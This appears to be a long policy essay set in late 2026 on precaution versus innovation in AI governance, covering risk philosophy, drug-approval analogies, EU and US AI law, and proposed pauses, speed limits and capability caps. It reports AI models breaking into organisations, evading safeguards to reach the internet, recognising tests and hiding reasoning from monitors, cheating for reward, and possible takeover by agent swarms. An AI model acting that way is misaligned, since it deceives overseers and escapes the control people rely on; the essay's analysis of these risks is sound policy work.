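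His other argument was that wealth protects people. Richer societies have better food, housing and hospitals, so a costly safety rule can cause deaths by making people poorer. In 1999 the economists Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi estimated that every $15 million of regulatory cost leads to about one extra death. By that estimate, a $150 million rule that saves five lives also causes about ten deaths. The estimate depends on how much income itself improves health, which is hard to separate from the effect of health on income. Still, the argument is a serious objection to expensive rules against small risks.

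Trial and error works less well when errors take a long time to show. Asbestos often causes cancer decades after a worker breathes it in. Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930, but nobody warned that they damage the ozone layer until 1974, when they were in use worldwide. Trial and error works even less well, as Joy argued, when a single error would be unacceptable. Wildavsky accepted prevention where people understand a danger well and can predict it. That exception does not cover the hardest cases, in which a danger is poorly understood and might be irreversible.

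Both situations occur in AI. A chatbot that gives silly answers embarrasses its maker within hours, and the maker can correct it. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations as early as April 2026, but the company did not disclose this until the end of July. The argument from wealth is also limited here, because in most of Jones's models extra consumption alone could not justify much risk of extinction.

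### When to plan for the worst

Sunstein himself accepted a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, had a more exact proposal in a 2006 paper, *A Core Precautionary Principle*. He started from maximin, a rule that tells people to choose the option with the best worst outcome. As a general guide to life it is absurd, because the worst outcome of crossing a road is death and nobody would ever cross one. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner argued that it becomes reasonable when four conditions hold:

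1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have outcomes they could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Advanced AI fits the condition on probabilities fairly well, since even the experts' estimates are guesses. The third condition also seems to hold, because extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. But the cautious option has to guarantee something tolerable, and Thiel would deny that a worldwide halt does so. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether the fourth condition is met.

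The second condition, about gains, is the hardest to meet. A comfortable person might not care much about becoming twice as rich, but someone with an incurable cancer cares a great deal about a possible cure. Gardiner's conditions therefore give much stronger support to precautions that sacrifice little than to a permanent ban. A security test that delays a release by a month gives up very little, so it meets the second condition even if AI's benefits are enormous.

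The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb, with Rupert Read and three other co-authors, argued in 2014 that risks of ruin, meaning losses from which there is no recovery, should be treated differently from other risks. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis averages gains and losses over many attempts, but someone who is ruined cannot try again. Small risks of ruin also add up when people keep taking them, like the yearly background risk in the survival example. They therefore wanted a strict principle with a narrow scope. If harm could spread across the world and never be undone, whoever wants to take the risk should bear the burden of proof. For local harm, they considered ordinary risk management enough. They classed the risks of nuclear power stations as local and those of genetically modified crops as global.

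Genetically modified crops show how much the rule depends on which risks are classed as ruinous. In 2016 the American National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine reviewed the evidence and found no sign that food from these crops was riskier to human health than other food. Taleb could reply that a good record is weak evidence against the risk of a rare disaster. If the yearly risk were one in a thousand, there would still be a 97 per cent chance of thirty years without a disaster. That is correct, but it also means no amount of ordinary experience could satisfy the rule.

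An AI system that could copy itself around the world and resist removal would belong among the risks for which Taleb recommends strict precaution, while a biased hiring program would not. But technological stagnation also carries risks of ruin, so banning a technology that might have reduced them is not automatically the safe choice. Treating ruin as a special kind of risk is reasonable, but policymakers still have to compare the risk of ruin from allowing a technology with the risk from banning it.

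### The two errors in drug approval

Medicine has the longest experience with a reversed burden of proof. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up approval of the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. In other countries, more than 10,000 babies were born with malformed limbs and other injuries after their mothers took it. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

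A regulator can err by approving a drug that harms people or by delaying one that would have helped them. The victims of a bad approval can usually be identified and can sue, but people who die while a good drug is under review rarely know that it might have saved them. Regulators therefore get most of the blame for approving harmful drugs, which gives them a reason to delay good ones too often.

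In a 2008 study, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated both the benefit and the harm of faster drug review. A 1992 law had let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. They estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. To measure the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. They estimated that at most about 56,000 years of life were lost, which they called an extreme upper bound. The lowest estimate of the benefit was about two and a half times that number.

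The gain in years of life is less certain than it appears, because the study converted it from an estimate in money of $14 billion to $31 billion. The study also compares fast review with slow review, and companies had to prove safety under both. It is therefore good evidence against needless delay, but not against requiring companies to prove safety.

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked in a 2019 paper how much proof the FDA should require. The conventional standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug passes its trial. The researchers weighed the harm of a wrong approval against the harm of a wrong rejection for each of 25 deadly diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, so the conventional standard was far too cautious. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, the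 best threshold was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the standard was slightly too lenient.

This is a strong argument for adjusting precaution to the stakes instead of choosing a single level for everything. It supports quick approval of AI tools that help dying patients. An accelerationist may apply it to useful AI in general, but a bad drug mainly harms people who chose to take it, and the regulator can withdraw it, whereas nobody can withdraw a widely copied model, which may harm people who never used it. Drug companies also know what a convincing trial looks like, while frontier developers have no equivalent because some models now recognise when someone is testing them. If a government demanded proof of safety today, the delay could last indefinitely.

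### Rules that favour the innovator

Max More, who had objected to Joy's call for relinquishment, proposed a "proactionary principle" in 2004. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. Under the principle, officials should rely on science instead of public fears, count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and keep restrictions in proportion to the likely harm. Apart from the burden of proof, the principle is close to the European Commission's version of precaution.

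In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies and business models by default. Government should step in beforehand only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Otherwise society can deal with problems as they arise, for example through the courts. His main evidence is the commercial internet, which grew in the United States under light rules in the 1990s.

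The internet is a good precedent for harms that people can repair but a weak one for irreversible harms, which Thierer's exception for serious harm could cover. His main disagreement with the Rio Declaration is about evidence, because Rio allows officials to act on a plausible threat and Thierer wants a compelling case first. If the harm is an accident that nobody survives, officials may not have a compelling case until it is too late to act.

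Europe's "innovation principle" came from industry. In 2013 the heads of about a dozen large companies, including Bayer, BASF and Dow, wrote to the leaders of the European Union. They asked that officials take full account of the effect on innovation whenever precautionary laws were under consideration. The European Risk Forum, which organised the letter, had chemical and tobacco companies among its members. The European Commission took up a version of the idea in 2018.

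The innovation principle could be a good rule even if its authors were self-interested. A better objection is that the Commission's guidelines of 2000 already required officials to weigh the drawbacks of acting, including lost inventions. A separate principle gives lost inventions extra weight without any argument that officials had been neglecting them.

### Whether Europe is more cautious

In *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), Jonathan Wiener, Michael Rogers and colleagues tested the common assumption that Europe follows the precautionary principle and the United States does not. They commissioned about a dozen detailed case studies. They also sampled 100 risks from a list of nearly 3,000 and compared how strictly each side regulated them between 1970 and 2004.

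They found little difference overall, with a slight shift towards greater strictness in Europe over the period. Europe was stricter about genetically modified crops, hormones in beef and climate change, while the United States was stricter about fine soot in the air and the risk of blood donors passing on mad cow disease. David Vogel argued instead, in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), that Europe had become clearly stricter since about 1990. He concentrated on prominent disputes over health, safety and the environment, while their sample also covered obscure risks, which may explain much of the disagreement.

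If Wiener and colleagues are right, the presence of the precautionary principle in a treaty is a poor guide to how strictly a government regulates. The principle is also hard to blame for stagnation on both sides of the Atlantic if the side that rejected it in name was about as cautious in practice.

### AI law in December 2026

Existing AI laws can be sorted in the same way. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to reversing the burden of proof, in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the Act's main list, however, providers carry out the assessment themselves and decide whether their own systems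 comply. No outside body takes part, according to the text of Article 43 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk after all. The Commission proposed to stop requiring such providers to register their systems. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* reports that the proposal failed, so these providers must still document their reasoning and enter their systems in a public database.

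None of the high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that would apply the rules. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that regulators will presume that a company that follows the standards has complied. Without the standards, companies would have had to prove compliance without knowing what evidence regulators would accept. Because the duties do not yet apply, they cannot have held back much AI so far, except through the cost of preparing for them.

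A newer European rule does press providers to show that their systems are safe. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general tools if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they reflect the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider therefore needs evidence that its safeguards work, and risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This form of precaution is workable because the harm is specific and engineers can test for it.

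The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to address dangers of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since August the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. These powers amount to full oversight and let officials act before a disaster. But developers do not need the office's permission to release a model, so the burden of proof has only partly shifted to them. The Act's other new duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot and marking AI-made content, only require disclosure.

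American state laws rely mainly on disclosure too. California's law on frontier developers has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), summarizes the recent state laws as requiring safety plans and reports of critical incidents, with Illinois also requiring safety audits. An audit goes further than disclosure because an outsider checks the company's claims, but it still does not make release depend on proof of safety.

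A disclosure law can constrain developers somewhat. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published plan, although this also gives the developer a reason to promise little. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have gone further by forbidding the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that rule and is much closer to California's.

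The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and six companies, is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so each company can choose its own.

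| Rule | What it requires | Who bears the burden of proof | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Assessment before sale, mostly by the provider itself | The provider | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU, ban on abusive sexual images | Adequate safeguards in tools that could foreseeably make them | Partly the provider | Applies |
| EU, most capable models | Managing the risk of large-scale harm | Shared: developers must document their work, and the AI Office can investigate | Applies |
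| EU, chatbots and AI-made content | Disclosure and marking | Not shifted | Applies |
| California | Published safety plans and incident reports | Not shifted | Applies |
| New York | Published safety plans and incident reports | Not shifted | Applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois | The same, with safety audits | Not shifted, but an outsider checks | Enacted |
| White House accord | Controls, audits and board supervision, by promise only | Not shifted | Voluntary |

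Congress has not yet passed a comparable national law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the main proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. The original bill would also have stopped states from adding their own duties in these areas. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build more capable AI, but, like the state laws, it would let developers release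 a model without first proving it safe.

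## Proposals to steer or slow development without stopping it

Existing AI laws mostly let developers decide what to build and how quickly. Some people who reject both stagnation and unrestrained development want to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Others want AI to keep advancing, but slowly enough for safety researchers to keep up.

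### Changing the order of inventions

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He thought governments and funders could still influence which technologies come first. This idea is now usually called differential technology development.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea of steering development into a policy principle in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They described three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from a dangerous one. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, like a better cooling system for a reactor. A defensive technology limits the harm, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger, like solar panels in place of coal. Governments can fund such technologies, delay the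 dangerous one, or do both.

Suppose a method for designing viruses will arrive in five years, and a vaccine that works against most of them in eight. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone releases such a virus, the three-year gap carries a 27 per cent chance of disaster. Funders could close the gap by bringing the vaccine forward two years and delaying the method by one. Science as a whole need not slow down, because researchers who stop working on the method can work on the vaccine.

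The principle's weakest point is that somebody must predict, years ahead, which technologies will protect people and which will endanger them. Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on these predictions. RLHF, an alignment method that became a product, shows how hard they are to make.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that centralised control was dangerous, but he thought AI might end in disaster. He proposed "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for defence but also for decentralisation and democracy. He argued that people should speed up technologies that let them protect themselves without putting anyone in charge.

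One of his examples is clean indoor air. Filters and certain ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill airborne viruses in schools and offices. They work against a natural flu as well as an engineered one, without anyone monitoring the people in the room. If enough such defences existed, a world with dangerous knowledge might not need the surveillance that Bostrom described.

Defences of this kind have to be installed almost everywhere, because an attacker needs only one gap. They would also do little against an AI system that could find ways around them faster than people could build new ones. Buterin seems to have recognised this difficulty. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested a very centralised measure for a movement that distrusts central control. If milder measures such as legal liability were not enough, governments could require a special chip in industrial-scale AI hardware.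 The hardware would need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep running. By withholding permission, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Permission would cover every machine or none, so nobody could exempt an ally.

### Toner's dynamism

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, thinks that much of the AI safety community has been too fond of control. In a 2025 essay she borrowed Virginia Postrel's distinction, from *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), between "stasists", who want an orderly, managed future, and "dynamists", who prefer open-ended experiment, competition and criticism. Toner argued that proposals to keep advanced AI in a few trusted hands are stasist, and that safety advocates should take the danger of concentrated power more seriously. She still wanted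 rules that help people notice and correct mistakes, such as requirements for companies to disclose what they are doing.

Another of her essays that year described a more practical mechanism, the "adaptation buffer". When a model first gains a dangerous ability, only a few companies can afford to build one like it. The cost then falls until many people can. Toner wants society to use the time in between. If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, for instance, its developer can lend it to the people who maintain that software so they can repair the flaws before criminals have a model as good.

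The buffer works best against misuse by outsiders. It gives no time to prepare for a system that escapes control inside the company that built it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It may also be too short for defences that take years, such as stockpiling vaccines.

### A research pause that ended

Biologists have already paused a promising line of research and then resumed it. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and scientists seem to have complied.

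About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with graded containment, in which precautions rose with the estimated danger. The safest experiments needed only good laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms with low air pressure to keep germs in. Riskier work also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and researchers first had to create these bacteria. The participants agreed to keep postponing a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any available containment.

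The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. Researchers got bacteria to produce human insulin in 1978, and patients could buy it by the early 1980s. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted signing because he thought the danger had been imaginary. But most of the experiments waited only about seven months for the Asilomar agreement, which was a short delay for finding out whether the danger was real.

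The Asilomar precedent fits AI only partly. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the guidelines, whereas frontier AI developers depend on investors and customers who expect new products. Berg himself wrote in 2008 that this kind of agreement comes too late once company scientists dominate a field. Biologists could also keep a weakened bacterium in a sealed room, but companies build AI models for release. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda, and the conference did not stop the Soviet Union from using genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme.

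The weakened bacteria are the most useful part of the precedent because they came from safety research and allowed riskier experiments to go ahead. A pause in AI would need to produce something comparable.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading projects might agree to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year. Nothing came of it at the time. In July 2026 employees of AI companies took up the idea of slowing AI development in an open letter, and the break-in at Hugging Face the same month made their case more urgent.

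OpenAI then stopped training its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that the model wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

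In September an internal OpenAI model got around its safeguards and accessed the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also dropped its plan to release Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

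Companies can slow down when they want to, and sometimes accept real losses to do so. But the release of Astra suggests that a pause achieves little if the company does not have to act on what it learns.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said in September that two things had changed his mind about the speed of AI development. AI had begun to contribute much more to building the next generation of AI, an early form of recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown him how agents could behave as a group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet.

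He also said he had seen little sense in the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, because the models of that time could not deceive, cheat or hack to any significant degree and so gave researchers little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger.

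The September plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He took this idea partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for a deal with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

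Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and OpenAI promised to do the same. But by early December, thezvi judged that evaluators were not getting everything an employee would, because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of selling it.
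2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the most advanced models and could block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
4. A new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build a more capable one.
5. A model that reached certain capability thresholds could not be trained or deployed unless safety and security had improved to match.

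He wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that companies would remain liable in court for harm even if they followed the new rules. The second and fifth principles would sometimes require a developer to satisfy an outsider before going ahead, which the state laws and the FRONTIER Act do not.

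### What the waiting period would do

Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. In an invented example, a company needs 120 days to build the first successor to its current model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next, so successive models take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, and so on.

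| Wait before each new model may help | Fifth successor arrives after | Tenth successor arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 days | 240 days |
| 14 days | 289 days | 366 days |
| 60 days | 473 days | 780 days |
| 90 days | 593 days | 1,050 days |

Without a wait, the last five models arrive within about a week, too quickly for anyone to study them. With a 90-day wait, they are at least three months apart. The wait slows development only a little at first and much more once the process becomes fast, as a control rod should. But it does not limit how much better each model is than the last. The example also assumes that work stops during the wait. In practice, people and older models would keep working, so the real delay would be shorter.

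Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that exempts safety research. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks even the legal version would allow companies to come dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The table partly supports him, since ten generations in three years could still advance AI a great deal.

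Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that the company wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and that no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks of delay postpones about as much progress as twelve weeks would have in 2025.

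Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying pretraining. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another pointed out that it was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if they saw the original schedule and were free to publish what they found.

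### Limits on capability

OpenAI's leaders have focused more on how capable AI becomes than on how fast it gets there. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a capability limit and stay below it until they can monitor AI better. He suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity.

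A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

OpenAI measured how well its models predicted a fixed portion of its own code that was not in their training data. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. The recent model also began to solve mathematical problems that had long been open, so small improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in what models can do.

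Pachocki expects more such changes between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he does not know what they will be. He also thinks AI could discover many improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than it helps researchers monitor the results. He did not propose the range from 0.70 to 0.68 as the limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

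Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a basis for limits because it also captures more efficient training methods. But companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, including teaching models to reason step by step. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all of that progress. Perplexity could work as one warning sign among several, but a law that relied on it alone would be easy to evade.

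Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. It endorses thresholds with safeguards, and says the test for passing the first one should be whether people can monitor the model. It also proposes limiting how much smarter than people AI may become. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. They would relax the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve.

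A waiting period postpones superintelligence without deciding whether anyone should build it. Limiting AI's intelligence relative to that of humans could rule out superintelligence for as long as people stay roughly as they are. Such a limit is a form of what Kurzweil calls fine-grained relinquishment. Its weakness is that nobody has a scale for comparing human and artificial intelligence. AI is already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

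### Rivals who keep going

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without them. Freedom Bunker, a website hostile to Amodei's plan, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic continued to release advanced models after calling for a slowdown. These examples are a good argument against relying on promises, and also an argument for a law, which would bind all the American companies at once.

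An American law would not bind China. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, that lead alone would let American companies delay a new capability by at most a year before a Chinese company reached it. Amodei hoped for a delay of a year or two.

He therefore wants to lengthen the lead by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three bills on these exports he asked Congress to pass. He also wants to stop distillation, which is training a model on the answers of someone else's better model. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, a slower American frontier would slow them too, and the time available would be longer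 than the present lead.

The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of such a race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the two sides, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and doubt about whether there is anything to win. In one outcome, both sides want to pause but each fears the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting, but a shortage of chips does not. If that is right, sharing evidence about accidents with Chinese officials would do more than Amodei's export controls.

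Export controls may even make an agreement harder to reach. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Inspectors would also need a way to check compliance with any agreement. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one running an existing model. The objection about China is therefore strongest against a long slowdown that relies on trust and weakest against a delay of weeks or a few months.

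### Who controls the brake

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator would become the danger. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and shut out smaller competitors.

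A president could punish a company he disliked by delaying its training runs. The same article reports that an agency could extend the 60-to-90-day wait, and without a limit on extensions, the wait could become a ban. A law could reduce this danger with a maximum delay, published criteria and a right of appeal to the courts. Officials would still have power over a handful of companies, but far less power than the world government that Thiel fears.

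The alternative is for the companies to decide for themselves when to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that an industry racing for money should not police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei asked for a slowdown. Even good rules may fail if companies treat them as paperwork. thezvi worries that a reluctant company could easily fill in a risk assessment without learning or changing anything. A regulator that can refuse a model is harder to satisfy this way, but Le Pogam would trust it less.

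### The case for a halt

Others think pacing is much too weak. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers train an AI system until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals line by line like ordinary software, and cannot check what goals it has acquired. Like Joy, they think even one accident could be too many. On this view, slowing down only postpones the disaster, so governments should stop all attempts to build superhuman AI.

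In September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to judging models case by case because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a new model will be. They warn that companies could then continue dangerous development with official approval. The release of Astra after inconclusive tests makes this a serious objection.

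Legislation also may be too slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, a criticism of an earlier Amodei essay, noted that almost three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT and California's fairly mild disclosure law. If dangerous systems are a year or two away, a law with five complicated parts may not pass until after they exist. A simple ban might be quicker to write, but it would hardly be easier to pass.

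80,000 Hours points out that during a halt people could keep using today's AI models and finding new uses for them, and thinks that society has barely begun to do so. Halting frontier development for a few years might therefore slow growth only slightly at first. Growth would slow more as those uses ran out, and a permanent ban would give up whatever better models could have done for medicine.

Rivals are an even greater problem for a halt than for a slowdown. One commenter on Amodei's delay used rough numbers to illustrate this: if things go well 80 per cent of the time when a careful company leads and 60 per cent when anyone else does, the careful company makes matters worse by stopping alone. That argument does not apply to a halt that includes everybody. Amodei calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable, and thezvi asks him to say whether he would want one if all the relevant countries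 took part. The answer matters because anyone who thinks a halt is desirable but infeasible should be working to make it feasible.

Paul Christiano supports slowing AI development now without claiming that disaster is certain. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks precautions could lower it. He wants the slowdown to last until companies and governments have the security, rules and risk management to slow down further when necessary. This seems the best answer to critics on both sides, because it does not require China to stop today and it prepares for a halt that may prove necessary. But it fails if a dangerous advance comes sooner than expected.

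### What researchers would have to deliver

According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei wants to use the time gained from a slowdown to improve operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). These are areas of work more than results, and a slowdown needs results that somebody can check.

The most urgent need is a test that a model cannot recognise as a test. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000. If it recognises half of the trials and behaves well in those regardless of its real tendencies, they need 6,000 trials for the same confidence. If it recognises every trial that matters, no number of trials is enough. Researchers therefore need trials that models cannot distinguish from real use,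 or a way to tell from a model's internal workings whether it believes it is being tested.

Developers also need a new way to monitor models at work. They now rely heavily on the reasoning that a model writes down, which becomes less useful if the model writes less when someone is reading. Pachocki cites a successor to this method as an example of what developers should achieve before they pass the first limit. Researchers could test a candidate method by training a model to hide a known bad habit and asking a separate team to find it using that method.

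Training has to improve as well. Christiano says that present methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. A real advance would reduce cheating even where trainers were not looking for it. Better protection for model weights also matters, because a thief who copied them would eliminate the lead that makes a slowdown possible.

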